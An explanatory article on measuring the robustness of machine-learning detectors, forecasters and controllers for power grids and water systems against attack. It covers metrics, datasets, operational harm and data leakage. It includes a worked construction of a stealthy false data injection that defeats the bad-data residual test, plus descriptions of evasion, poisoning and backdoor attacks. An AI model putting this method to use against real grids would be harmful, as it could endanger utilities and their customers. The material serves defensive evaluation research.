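# How to measure machine-learning models under attack in power grids and other critical infrastructure

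## What the models do, how they are attacked, and the basic measures

Power grids, water works, gas pipelines and railways are monitored constantly. Sensors measure voltage, flow, pressure or position, a telemetry network carries the readings to a control centre, and operators and software act on them. Machine-learning models, which fit their parameters to past examples, now do part of this work. An intruder can reach these models through the network that feeds them. It is well established that intruders do get in. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from a task force of the engineering society IEEE, cites the coordinated attacks on the Ukrainian grid in 2015 and 2016. Measuring a model under attack means finding out how often its output is wrong when someone is trying to cause errors, and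 what the consequences of those errors are.

### What the models are for

In security work, the models mainly detect attacks. A detector reads network traffic, physical measurements or both, and labels each observation as normal or an attack. Some detectors look for any kind of intrusion, while others look only for false data injection (FDI), in which an attacker alters measurements on their way to the control centre.

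Most other uses concern the ordinary running of the grid, and *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reviews many of them. Load forecasting predicts demand, often with recurrent neural networks, which suit time-series data. Stability assessment predicts whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance such as the loss of a line. Engineers can simulate the disturbance second by second, but a classifier can predict the outcome faster. The iTesla project built such a tool from decision trees for the European transmission system. Researchers have also used neural networks for state estimation, which infers the grid's voltages and angles from meter readings, and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward, usually in a simulator) for emergency control, voltage control and battery management.

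The effect of a wrong output depends on how the model is used. Zografopoulos and colleagues list the likely results: a corrupted forecast leads to bad generation schedules and too little reserve, a deceived detector lets an intrusion through, and a deceived controller may take actions that destabilise the grid. The way to measure errors also depends on the type of output. A detector's errors can be counted, a forecasting model's errors are measured by their size, and a controller's errors can be seen only in how the grid responds. The measures defined below are for models that sort observations into classes.

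Water, gas and transport systems use the same kinds of model. In waterworks, detectors monitor for tampering with pumps, valves and quality sensors. The preprint *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), for example, combines recorded water-quality readings with a simulated pipe network and a library of attacks and faults. Gas-pipeline detectors monitor control traffic and pressure. In transport, models forecast traffic and flag intrusions in signalling and vehicle networks.

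### Attacks on the plant and attacks on the model

Papers in this field use "attack" for two different things, and a score means little until one knows which of them the authors tested.

In an attack on the plant, the intruder targets the grid or the pumping station rather than the detector, and the test measures how many of these intrusions the detector notices. The attacks are usually already in the dataset and were staged without a particular detector in mind. In an attack on the model, the intruder chooses the inputs or the training data to make that specific model fail. Any model can be attacked this way. For example, an attacker can distort a load forecaster's predictions even though the forecaster does not classify anything as an attack.

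Attacks on a grid and attacks on the model that detects them are easy to confuse, because a detector can face both at once and both can involve altered measurements. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2024) even describes attacks on models as "a refined form of False Data Injection" (FDI). But a detector can perform very differently against the two. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, a preprint, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on earlier data and tested it on later recordings of ransomware, backdoors, FDI and other intrusions. It scored 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the researchers altered the detector's own inputs to mislead it, its score fell to 0.67 under one attack and 0.34 under a stronger one. They add that nobody could carry out either attack as a realistic manipulation of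 a grid, so the low scores describe a worst case. Even so, a high score on recorded intrusions does not show that a detector will withstand an intruder who has studied it.

### State estimation and the stealthy injection

The best-known attack on the plant exploits a weakness in state estimation. Engineers describe the state of a grid by the voltage magnitude and angle at each bus, a bus being a node where lines, generators and consumers connect. The control centre works the state out from more readings than it strictly needs, so that errors in single meters average out. In the simplified linear model of the grid, the relation is

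z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x the list of n unknown state values, e the meter errors, and H a matrix that follows from the layout of the grid and the impedances of its lines. The usual estimate is the weighted least-squares solution

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

in which W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the actual readings and the readings that the estimated state predicts. The operator's bad-data test raises a flag when the length of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a limit τ, which operators can derive from the assumed meter noise with a chi-square test.

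A system with three meters is enough to show the weakness. Suppose two identical lines join a power station to a town, and each degree of angle difference between the two ends drives 10 MW through each line. The only unknown, x, is that angle difference. One meter reads the flow on each line and a third reads the town's total demand, so H is the column (10, 10, 20). The meters read 51, 47 and 101 MW. With equal weights the estimate is

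x̂ = (10×51 + 10×47 + 20×101) / (10² + 10² + 20²) = 3000/600 = 5 degrees

At five degrees, the predicted readings are 50, 50 and 100 MW, so the residuals are 1, −3 and 1 MW, and the length of the residual vector is √11, or about 3.3 MW. In this example, the alarm limit is 5 MW, and an attacker wants the control centre to overestimate the town's power draw by 20 MW.

| Case | Readings (MW) | Estimated angle | Residuals (MW) | Length (MW) | Result |
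|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 51, 47, 101 | 5.0° | 1, −3, 1 | 3.3 | no alarm |
| 20 MW added to the demand meter only | 51, 47, 121 | 5.7° | −5.7, −9.7, 7.7 | 13.6 | alarm |
| 10, 10 and 20 MW added to the three meters | 61, 57, 121 | 6.0° | 1, −3, 1 | 3.3 | no alarm |

The clumsy attack fails because the line meters' readings are inconsistent with the demand meter's. In the last row, the attacker changes all three readings consistently, so the residuals are exactly the same as for the unaltered readings.

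Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works on any grid the linear model describes. Let the attacker add a = Hc to the readings, where c is any error they wish to plant in the state. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

In the example, c is one degree. The injection cancels out of the residual, which is therefore the same with and without the attack. No choice of τ can separate the two cases, so a better detector has to use other information, such as the grid's history or the network traffic. On a simulated 14-bus grid, Hoque and colleagues measured a change in the residual of about 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

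Liu and colleagues stress that the attacker must know H and be able to alter the right meters. Normally only the control centre has H, and it changes with every maintenance outage. Access to any set of more than m − n meters always suffices (all three in the example), but fewer are often enough. On a simulated 300-bus grid with 1,122 meters, planting a chosen error in one state value took only 10 meters in most cases. Real grids are also nonlinear, so an injection computed from the linear model may still be detectable. Irfan, Sadighian and colleagues (2023), in *False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grids*, name overloaded lines and needless disconnection of customers among the damage. Liu and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the effect depends on what the control centre does with the estimate and that an experienced operator may notice something is wrong.

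### How attackers go after the model

The standard vocabulary for attacks comes from a taxonomy by the US standards institute, NIST (2025), which sorts them partly by the stage at which they happen.

An **evasion attack** changes the inputs to a trained model at run time so that it gives a wrong answer. For a detector, this may be a missed intrusion or a false alarm, and the preprint *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (Islam and Shihavuddin, 2026) counts both as successes for the attacker. A test has to limit the size of the change, because otherwise the attacker could replace the input altogether, and this limit is called the perturbation budget. The preprint measures the budget in standard deviations of each input over the training data, and its common setting allows half a standard deviation.

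A **poisoning attack** changes the training data so that the trained model fails. The crudest version flips labels, marking some attacks as normal operation and some normal operation as attacks. Islam and Shihavuddin flip 5, 10 or 20% of the labels at random. In a subtler version, called a backdoor, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data, and the model misbehaves only when that pattern appears in its inputs after training.

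Evasion attacks also differ in what the attacker knows:

- A **white-box attack** uses the model's own gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each input. NIST defines the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system, and justifies the strong assumption as a test against the worst case.
- A **transferred attack** uses a substitute model. The attacker trains it on similar data, builds the attack against it, and hopes that the real model makes the same mistake. NIST's taxonomy has a wide middle category, "gray-box", for attackers with partial knowledge, and many transferred attacks belong there.
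- A **black-box attack** uses only the model's answers to queries. Islam and Shihavuddin allow most of theirs about 600 queries for each observation they try to disguise.

Not every attack works on every model. Decision-tree ensembles, which are common in this field, have no useful gradients, so gradient-based white-box attacks cannot be used on them. A tree model that performs well may therefore only have faced weaker attacks. Papers also differ in which attackers they consider. Of the 34 papers on attacks against grid models that Sánchez and colleagues surveyed, ten considered only white-box attackers, eight only black-box and six only gray-box. Two papers that both report "robustness" may therefore have measured it against quite different attackers. Sánchez and colleagues argue for testing against all three types, because keeping the model secret is not a reliable defense.

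### Counting right and wrong answers

For any attack, scoring a detector starts with the confusion matrix, a table of four counts. If 100 of 1,000 observations are attacks, the base rate (the share of attacks among all observations) is 10%.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The common measures all come from these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
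|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of attacks that raise an alarm | 80/100 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | share of normal observations that raise an alarm | 45/900 | 0.05 |
| Precision | share of alarms that are real attacks | 80/125 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy | share of all observations with the right label | 935/1000 | 0.935 |
| F1, attack class | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2×0.64×0.80/(0.64+0.80) | 0.71 |
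| F1, normal class | the same, with "normal" as the class to find | 2×855/(2×855+45+20) | 0.96 |
| Macro-F1 | plain average of the two F1 scores | (0.71+0.96)/2 | 0.84 |

F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the smaller of precision and recall. A detector therefore cannot get a good F1 by raising an alarm at everything (perfect recall, poor precision) or by flagging only the one case it is sure of. Macro-F1 gives both classes the same weight however many observations each has, whereas accuracy gives more weight to the larger class. A detector that never raises an alarm would have an accuracy of 0.90 in this example, only slightly below the real detector's 0.935, and its accuracy would be even higher if attacks were rarer.

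### Moving the threshold

Most detectors produce an anomaly score for each observation, and an alarm follows when the score exceeds the detection threshold. The confusion matrix above belongs to a single threshold. Here is the same imaginary detector at four:

| Threshold | Attacks flagged (of 100) | Normal flagged (of 900) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
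| 0.9 | 50 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 80 | 45 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 95 | 180 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, with one point per threshold. It runs from (0, 0), where nothing raises an alarm, to (1, 1), where everything does. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal observation. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an area of about 0.94.

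Plotting precision against recall gives the precision-recall curve. The area under it, computed by weighting the precision at each threshold by the recall gained there, is about 0.67. The detector is the same in both plots, but the ROC curve treats each class separately and so ignores the base rate, while precision compares the 45 false alarms with the 80 correct ones. Both areas also average over thresholds that no operator would choose, whereas a utility has to run its detector at a single threshold.

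### The chance floor

Each score needs to be compared with its chance floor, which is the score of a detector that guesses at random in proportion to the class shares. For most of these measures, the floor is above 0. In the example, such a detector would flag a random 10% of observations. It would catch 10% of the attacks, and 10% of its alarms would be real, so its F1 would be 0.10 on attacks. Its F1 on normal observations would be 0.90. The average of the two is 0.50, as it is for any base rate when there are two classes. Random scores give an area of 0.50 under the ROC curve and an area equal to the base rate, here 0.10, under the precision-recall curve.

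Because of that last floor, precision-recall area misleads people when attacks are common in the test data. In Islam and Shihavuddin's main dataset, 71% of the rows are attacks. Next to their results, they report floors of 0.501 for both macro-F1 and ROC area, and 0.710 for precision-recall area. With the inputs reduced to eight dimensions, their random forest reached a precision-recall area of 0.793, only 0.08 above guessing. The same model's macro-F1 of 0.586 gives a fairer impression.

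A second useful baseline is a constant predictor, which labels every observation as the larger class. On that dataset its macro-F1 is 0.415, the average of 0.83 for the attack class and zero for the other. Researchers should report both baselines because real models sometimes score below them. In *AquaSense-ICS*, no model beat the constant predictor's macro-F1 of 0.465 when the test data came from a later period or contained a type of attack absent from training. Those models also scored below weighted random guessing, which gets a macro-F1 of about 0.5 with two classes.

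### The public datasets

The same few sources of test data recur throughout the literature.

- **MSU/ORNL power system**: measurements, relay data and logs from a laboratory grid at Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 128 features in 15 files, each of which, according to the preprint *Stop Early, Stay Simple* (2026), records the same 37 scenarios.
- **Gas pipeline**: control traffic from a laboratory gas pipeline, from the same maintainer as MSU/ORNL, with 16 features and a label for attacks.
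- **SWaT** (Secure Water Treatment): sensor and actuator data from a small working treatment plant in Singapore, first in normal operation and then under staged attacks.
- **WADI** (Water Distribution): a companion to SWaT from the same laboratory, covering a distribution network.
- **HAI**: data from a South Korean testbed that links boiler, turbine and water-treatment equipment to a simulation of power generation.
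- **BATADAL**: simulated readings from a town's water network, made for a public contest between attack-detection algorithms.
- **IEC-104 traffic**: network recordings in a protocol that control centres use to talk to substations; Hoque and colleagues use traces from real and virtual substations with labelled attacks.
- **IEEE 14-bus and 118-bus cases**: standard grid models with 14 and 118 nodes, which contain no recorded attacks, so that each study simulates its own measurements and injections.

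## Choosing a measure that reflects harm to the infrastructure

An evaluation should begin by naming the failure that would matter to the people who run the system and to their customers. For an intrusion detector, the number of missed intrusions is a fairly close measure of that failure. A load forecaster or a voltage controller does harm only through its effects on the grid, such as a generator left switched off or a line carrying too much current. Studies often name this harm but measure something else. *Trustworthiness of Deep Learning Under Adversarial Attacks in Power Systems* (2025), for example, warns of blackouts and cascading failures but sets out to measure how attacks affect the models' performance. Zhang and colleagues list impact analysis among the topics that still need research.

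| Model | Usual benchmark measure | Operational measure |
|---|---|---|
| Load forecaster | percentage error | extra generation cost, unserved energy |
| Stability assessment | accuracy | missed unstable cases, needless interventions |
| State estimation | average error | overloads, voltage violations, wasted switching |
| Control agent | reward | time survived, load shed, recovery time |

Most benchmark measures need only the model's outputs and the correct answers. Most operational measures also need a simulation of the grid to work out how operators and equipment would respond to a wrong output.

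### Load forecasts

Large power stations take hours to start, so operators decide a day ahead which ones to run. This decision, known as unit commitment, relies on the load forecast. The next day, a second calculation, economic dispatch, divides the actual demand among the stations that are running. Operators also keep some spare capacity, the reserve, in case the forecast is too low. If the reserve runs out, they have to disconnect customers, which engineers call load shedding, and the energy those customers would have used is the unserved energy:

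unserved energy = Σ max(0, D − F − R) × Δt

Here D is the actual demand in a period, F the forecast that the operators scheduled for, R the reserve and Δt the length of the period. The usual benchmark measure is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average of |F − D|/D. It treats forecasts that are too high the same as forecasts that are too low, and it does not depend on R.

Suppose demand is 1,000 MW for ten hours and the reserve is 40 MW. Assume also that keeping an unneeded megawatt of plant ready costs $10 an hour, that energy from the reserve costs $100 per MWh more than scheduled energy, and that society loses $10,000 for each MWh that customers go without. The example leaves out the small savings from plant that never starts.

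| Forecast | MAPE | Reserve energy used | Unserved energy | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW too high for 10 hours | 5% | 0 | 0 | $5,000 |
| 40 MW too low for 10 hours | 4% | 400 MWh | 0 | $40,000 |
| 50 MW too low for 10 hours | 5% | 400 MWh | 100 MWh | $1,040,000 |
| 100 MW too low for 5 hours, then correct | 5% | 200 MWh | 300 MWh | $3,020,000 |

Three of these forecasts have the same percentage error, but their costs differ by a factor of about 600. The cost jumps once the shortfall exceeds the reserve, so an attacker can do the most damage by making the forecast too low and concentrating the error in a few hours. The price of unserved energy is the most debatable assumption. At $1,000 per MWh instead of $10,000, the forecast that is 50 MW too low would still cost 28 times as much as the one that is 50 MW too high.

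Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, traced the effect of an attack on load forecasts through to dispatch. They trained three neural networks on Swiss demand, which mostly lies between 6,500 and 9,500 MW, and assumed that the attacker could change each temperature forecast that a utility downloads from a weather service by up to 4°F. They then fed the load forecasts into a simulated system with seven generators, 11,900 MW of capacity and a 3% reserve. Without an attack, the networks' percentage errors were between 1.5% and 1.7%.

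| | Transferred attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage error, range over the three networks | 9.0–12.7% | 11.7–13.1% |
| Days with load shedding, out of 70 | 19 | 22 |
| Days on which demand rose or fell faster than the running generators could follow, out of 70 | 63 | 60 |

The black-box attack caused larger forecast errors on all three networks and more days of load shedding. It caused three fewer days in 70 on which the generators could not keep up, but that difference could easily be chance. More importantly, the most common failure had little to do with the average level of the forecast. The attack flattened the morning rise in the demand forecast, so the operators scheduled too few generators to follow the actual rise. When the attacker pushed the forecast up instead, the harm was financial. On some days, the extra cost was four or five times the normal hourly cost of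 about $72,000, or roughly a fifth of a normal day's bill.

The first study left out the power lines. A follow-up, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), applied the same Swiss demand to the IEEE 14-bus grid over 122 test days. With clean forecasts, the grid never shed load. An attacker who knew the grid's layout and could shift temperatures by 5°F caused load shedding on more than 100 of those days, and altering the forecast for a single bus was enough on more than 40. The grid's total capacity was over one and a half times the yearly peak, but the false forecasts had left too many power stations switched off, or left the power unable to reach customers without overloading a line.

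Both studies probably overstate how often customers would lose power. Their simulations shed load whenever the committed generators cannot meet demand, whereas real operators can update the forecast during the day, import power or start a fast gas turbine. Both studies also count days with a shortfall, so a tiny shortfall counts as much as a severe one. Reporting the unserved energy in MWh would distinguish the two.

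The relevant harm also depends on who uses the forecast. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025), a preprint, studies how attacks on load forecasts affect the restoration of a local grid, where the natural measure is how much load the operators can reconnect and how soon. Factories use price forecasts to move their work to cheap hours, so the order of the prices matters more to them than the level. Suppose a factory needs to run for one of two hours, and the true prices are €60 and €50 per MWh. A forecast of €90 and €80 is wrong by €30 in both hours, but the factory still picks the cheaper hour and loses nothing. A forecast of €54 and €56 is wrong by only €6 in each hour, but it leads the factory to pick the wrong one and pay €10 per MWh more. The preprint *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*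 (2026) compares two attacks on price forecasts. An untargeted attack produced larger forecast errors than what the preprint calls the mirror attack, but forecast error alone is not enough to tell which attack costs a factory more.

### Stability assessments

Accuracy gives equal weight to the two kinds of mistake a stability classifier can make. If it labels an unstable grid stable, nobody acts and the voltage may collapse. If it labels a stable grid unstable, operators or automatic systems may intervene unnecessarily.

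Two 2025 studies of short-term voltage stability, which concerns the first seconds after a fault, measure robustness mainly by accuracy. Both simulate the IEEE 39-bus grid. Li, Zhang and Li (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Resilience in Power Systems*, use test accuracy as their primary measure but also report F1 and the area under the ROC curve. Their best model reached 96.66% accuracy under attacks that combined white-box changes with interrupted data, and 94.13% under the black-box version. The second result misses their engineering requirement of accuracy above 95%. In their design, an "unstable" verdict triggers emergency control, while monitoring continues after a "stable" one, so a false alarm and a missed instability would have quite different consequences.

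The second study, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *QSTAformer*, a preprint, reports 99.91% accuracy on clean data and an average of 95.43% under three kinds of attack. About 48% of its cases are unstable, so 1,000 such cases would include 484 unstable and 516 stable ones, and the model would get about 46 wrong. The accuracy figure does not show which 46. Here are two imaginary classifiers that fit it equally well, on the assumption that a missed unstable case costs $5 million and a needless intervention $100,000:

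| | Missed unstable cases | Needless interventions | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 40 | 6 | 95.4% | $200.6 million |
| Classifier B | 6 | 40 | 95.4% | $34 million |

Reporting the two counts separately would take one extra line in a results table and no further simulation. An operator could then apply their own costs to each.

In *QSTAformer*, accuracy on much of the dataset measures agreement with a clustering algorithm. Li and colleagues began with 2,040 simulated faults, of which 192 were clearly stable, 698 clearly unstable and 1,150 undecidable. They used a clustering algorithm to label the undecidable ones, then a generative network to add 7,960 artificial cases, for a total of 10,000. The clear cases are better for counting missed collapses, because there the simulation itself shows what the voltage did. The undecidable cases still deserve a separate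 score, because a small change to the inputs is most likely to change the classification there.

### State estimates

The usual measure for a learned state estimator is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between estimated and true voltages over all buses. An operator, however, needs to know whether a voltage or a line flow is within its limit. If a line with a limit of 100 MW carries 110 MW and the estimate is 90 MW, the operator does not relieve the overload. The same 20 MW error on a line carrying 40 MW would probably change nothing.

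The master's thesis *On Adversarial Robustness of Data-Driven State Estimation Techniques* (Afrin, 2023) measured both the error and some of its consequences. It simulated a 33-bus distribution grid with voltage sensors at only six buses and used learned models to estimate the voltages at the rest. Whenever the estimated voltage at one bus was more than 5% from its nominal value, a simple controller changed the tap of a transformer, the setting that raises or lowers the voltage downstream. On a simulated day without an attack, the controller detected a low voltage at 7:30 a.m., corrected it and kept the bus within its limits.

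Afrin then altered the sensor readings, using transferred attacks. One version of the attack leaves alone any reading that normally varies little, because a change there is more likely to set off the bad-data test. These are some of the results for one of the two estimators over a single day:

| Attack | Substitute model | Needless tap changes | Voltage violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | convolutional, ReLU units | 6 | 1 |
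| Standard | convolutional, tanh units | 10 | 83 |
| Standard | fully connected, ReLU units | 68 | 0 |
| Stealthier | convolutional, ReLU units | 21 | 88 |
| Stealthier | fully connected, ReLU units | 96 | 0 |

(ReLU and tanh are two common functions for the units of a neural network.) The day had 96 quarter-hour steps, so in the last row the controller ordered a needless tap change at every step. The voltage never left its limits, but a transformer that switches this often wears out early. In the second row, the controller ordered only ten needless changes, but the bus had 83 voltage violations. Someone who counted only violations would consider the last attack harmless, and someone who counted only tap changes would consider the second mild. The results should include both numbers because one kind of harm can increase while the other decreases.

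The direction of the errors matters here, as it does in load forecasting. A white-box attacker can push most voltage estimates upward. The controller then lowers the tap to correct a voltage that only appears too high, which leaves customers with a voltage that is too low. An untargeted attack with the same perturbation budget moved the estimates in both directions, and the controller raised the tap at some times and lowered it at others. Afrin's counts come from one day, one transformer and one control rule, so they are better evidence that the harms differ than of their size on another grid.

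### Control agents

A control agent trained by reinforcement learning maximises its reward, a number that its designers compute at each step from quantities such as operating cost, energy losses and distance from voltage limits. Using the total reward as the agent's score can hide a blackout. Suppose one agent earns 12 points an hour but the grid collapses after 20 hours, while another earns 10 points an hour and keeps the grid running for the full 24. Both score 240 points. A designer can add a large penalty for collapse, but the score then depends mostly on the size of that penalty, and rewards cannot be compared between papers that use different penalties.

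Three physical measures avoid the problem. Time survived is how long the grid runs before it collapses, as a share of the planned test. Load shed is the energy that customers did not receive, in MWh. Recovery time runs from the end of the attack until voltages and flows are back within their limits and stay there. Runs that never recover have no recovery time, so an evaluator has to report their share separately. Otherwise, an agent that rarely recovers could appear to recover quickly. Load shed can also mislead, because an agent that loses the grid in the first hour is recorded as shedding nothing afterwards unless the evaluator counts the whole blackout as unserved energy.

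Each measure also needs two baselines. Running the same scenario without the attack shows how much of the harm comes from the attack rather than from difficult operating conditions. Running the attacked scenario with an agent that does nothing shows whether the learned agent helps. For example, if the learned agent sheds 30 MWh without the attack and 80 MWh with it, the attack accounts for 50 MWh. If the do-nothing agent would have shed 60 MWh under the same attack, the operator would have been better off switching the learned agent off during the attack.

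The best-known public tests of such agents are the Learning to Run a Power Network contests, organised by the French grid operator RTE. Contestants submit agents that run a grid for days or weeks of simulated time, and a run ends early if the grid collapses. The scoring uses operating costs and penalises blackouts, so it is closer to an operational measure than a training reward would be. In one track of the 2020 contest, an opponent disconnected power lines while the agent ran the grid. The opponent attacked only the grid itself and the agent still saw correct measurements, so a good score in that track does not show that an agent can cope with falsified readings.

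### Proven bounds on constraint violation

All the measures so far depend on which attacks the evaluator tried. For some neural networks, an evaluator can instead prove a limit on how far any input in a given range can push the network's output past a constraint, such as a generator's maximum power. This method suits networks that replace slow grid calculations, such as those that decide how much each generator should produce.

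The proof works because a ReLU unit is very simple. It computes y = max(0, s), where s is a weighted sum of its inputs, so it is either off (y = 0) or on (y = s). If M is a number larger than |s| can ever be, four linear inequalities and one variable b, which must be 0 or 1, describe the unit exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ Mb, y ≤ s + M(1 − b)

The inequalities force y to be 0 when b = 0 and to equal s when b = 1. Writing every unit this way turns the network into a set of linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables. The evaluator adds the permitted range of inputs and uses an optimisation program to find the largest constraint violation. If the program finishes, it returns the true maximum and the input that causes it. If it stops early, it can still return an upper bound.

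A network with one unit is small enough to check by hand. Suppose it sets the output p of a generator from the demand reading d, both in MW:

p = 540 + 0.7 × max(0, d − 900)

The generator's limit is 600 MW. Tests at demands of 820, 880, 940 and 980 MW give outputs of 540, 540, 568 and 596 MW, so every test passes. But the largest output over the whole range from 800 to 1,000 MW is 610 MW, which is 10 MW above the limit. If an attacker can also raise the demand reading by 30 MW, the range extends to 1,030 MW and the largest violation is 31 MW. No attack within that range, known or unknown, can cause a larger violation.

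This is a stronger statement than any number of failed attacks can support, but it covers only the constraint the evaluator wrote down. Suppose the true demand is 980 MW and the attacker changes the reading to 940 MW. The network orders 568 MW instead of 596 MW. No generator exceeds its limit, so the violation is zero, but the grid is now 28 MW short of power. To catch this, the evaluator would have to add the true demand to the problem and bound the shortfall as well. The bound also doesn't measure how often the worst case occurs or how long it lasts. Duration matters because a line can often tolerate an overload for ten minutes that would damage it in an hour. If the constraints come from a simplified model of the grid, the guarantee holds for that model but may fail on the real grid.

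Computation also limits the method. Each unit adds a yes-or-no variable, which can double the number of combinations, so for large networks the program may return only a loose bound. Retraining changes the weights, so it requires a new proof. For a controller, a bound on each decision does not guarantee that a long sequence of decisions keeps the grid stable, because each decision changes the inputs to the next.

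### The case for accuracy

Anyone with the test data can compute a simple error measure, such as a percentage error or an accuracy, in seconds and get the same answer. This makes results easier to compare across papers, at least on the same data. Chen and colleagues, for example, could check that their forecast errors were similar to those in other recent work before running any attacks. Operational results are harder to compare because they depend on the simulated grid, its reserve, its prices and the operators' assumed reactions. Two groups can attack the same forecaster and report very different amounts of unserved energy because one assumed a larger reserve.

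Operational measures can also be too coarse. With 40 MW of reserve, a forecast that is 5 MW too low and one that is 35 MW too low both result in zero unserved energy. The second is much closer to causing a shortfall, and the percentage error shows this. For the same reason, accuracy is useful during development, when an engineer wants to check whether a change to the model helped without waiting for a year of simulated dispatch. Later comparisons, such as how much of its clean score a model keeps under attack or how often an attack succeeds, can use either kind of measure.

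Only control agents need a full simulation. For other models, some measures capture much of the operational harm without one. For a load forecaster, an evaluator can report the share of hours in which the forecast falls below demand by more than the reserve. In the ten-hour example, this is 0% for the forecast that is 50 MW too high and 100% for the one that is 50 MW too low, although their percentage errors are equal. For a stability classifier, the counts of missed instabilities and false alarms are enough. For a state estimator, the evaluator can compare the estimates with the voltage limits and count the missed violations and the false ones. Before simulating any control, Afrin made a similar check of how accurately the estimates identified voltages outside the 5% band.

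## Building test data that does not inflate the score

Every measure described so far, from macro-F1 to unserved energy, compares a model's answers with the right ones on test data. If the model saw those answers, or something very close to them, during training, all the measures are inflated, and switching between them doesn't help. Islam and Shihavuddin trained a detector that reached a macro-F1 of 0.905 on a flawed split of the data. Its areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves were also high, at 0.970 and 0.986. When they split the same data more carefully, the macro-F1 was 0.594, not far above the chance floor of 0.50.

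### How near-copies leak into training

Researchers usually pick test rows at random. This works when the rows are independent, but a meter that reads 51 MW now will probably read about 51 MW a second later. Suppose a researcher randomly picks 800 of a recording's 1,000 consecutive rows for training and keeps the other 200 for testing. A test row has no immediate neighbour in the training data only if both its neighbours are also test rows, which happens about 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). So about 192 of the 200 test rows are next to a training row with almost the same readings and, except where an attack starts or stops, the same label. A model can get these rows right by memorising the neighbour. If the researcher instead trains on the first 800 rows and tests on the last 200, only one test row has a neighbour in the training data.

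Hoque and colleagues call this adjacency leakage and separate it from drift, the change over time in what normal operation looks like. Both make scores on a shuffled test higher than scores on later data. Leakage is a fault in the test, because a detector in operation isn't given the correct label for the reading one second earlier. A good test should include drift, however, because the detector will face it in service, where it also changes how often a fixed threshold raises false alarms.

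### The size of the leak on MSU/ORNL

Judging from the order of the rows, Islam and Shihavuddin concluded that each of the 15 MSU/ORNL files keeps about one in every hundred samples of a longer recording. Even so, neighbouring rows are nearly identical. They counted a test row as having a near-copy if some training row lay within a distance of 0.1 after they had rescaled all 128 features to a standard deviation of 1. At that distance, the features differ on average by less than 1% of a standard deviation. They then tested one tuned tree ensemble, LightGBM, under several splits:

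| Split | Test rows with a near-copy in training | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows from all files | 45.8% | 0.905 |
| Random rows within each file | 46.0% | 0.906 |
| Earlier rows of each scenario for training, later rows for testing | not given | 0.601 |
| Whole files held out | 5.0% | 0.594 |

Only the choice of rows changed between these tests. Retuning the model for the held-out files raised the score by only 0.009. The score fell mostly because the detector labelled most normal events in unseen files as attacks. Deleting exact duplicates would not have prevented the problem, because the pooled data contained none.

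The 45.8% probably understates the leak. If the model had got every near-copy right and done no better on the other rows than it did on unseen files, its macro-F1 would have been lower, at roughly 0.8, so rows with slightly less similar counterparts in training must have benefited too. Islam and Shihavuddin measured how the advantage fades with distance from the nearest training row and fitted an exponential curve with a decay length of 2.5 rows, which leaves about 37% of the advantage at that distance and 2% at ten rows. The curve predicted the scores of five other splits to within 0.02.

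The third row of the table shows that leakage between neighbouring rows of data caused almost all of the score inflation on this dataset. The model scored nearly the same on later rows of the same recordings as on different recordings, once neighbouring rows were no longer split between training and test data.

The leak also distorted the comparison between models. Three newer models for tabular data scored between 0.63 and 0.77 on random rows, far behind LightGBM's 0.905. With whole files held out, all four scored between 0.59 and 0.60, so LightGBM's lead had come mainly from exploiting the near-copies. Islam and Shihavuddin checked five earlier studies of the dataset, which reported accuracy or macro-F1 between 0.89 and 0.94. All five took training and test rows from every file. The preprint did not rerun these studies, and nobody has shown how far their scores would fall, but the scores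 are weak evidence that the detectors work on a new recording. Most of the preprint's own attack results call for the same caution because they come from detectors trained on the random-row split.

### Why simulated grids showed little inflation

Islam and Shihavuddin repeated the comparison on three other sources:

| Data | What they held out | Drop in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MSU/ORNL | whole files | 0.311 |
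| Gas pipeline | blocks of time | 0.051 |
| Simulated 118-bus grid | whole days | 0.026 |
| Simulated 14-bus grid | whole days | 0.009 |

On the simulated grids, no test row had a near-copy in the training data. The simulator took a snapshot every 15 minutes, so the load changed between snapshots, and it added fresh random noise to every measurement. The noise alone explains much of this result, because two snapshots of an identical grid state would still differ slightly in all 726 features of the larger grid, and those differences add up to a distance well above 0.1.

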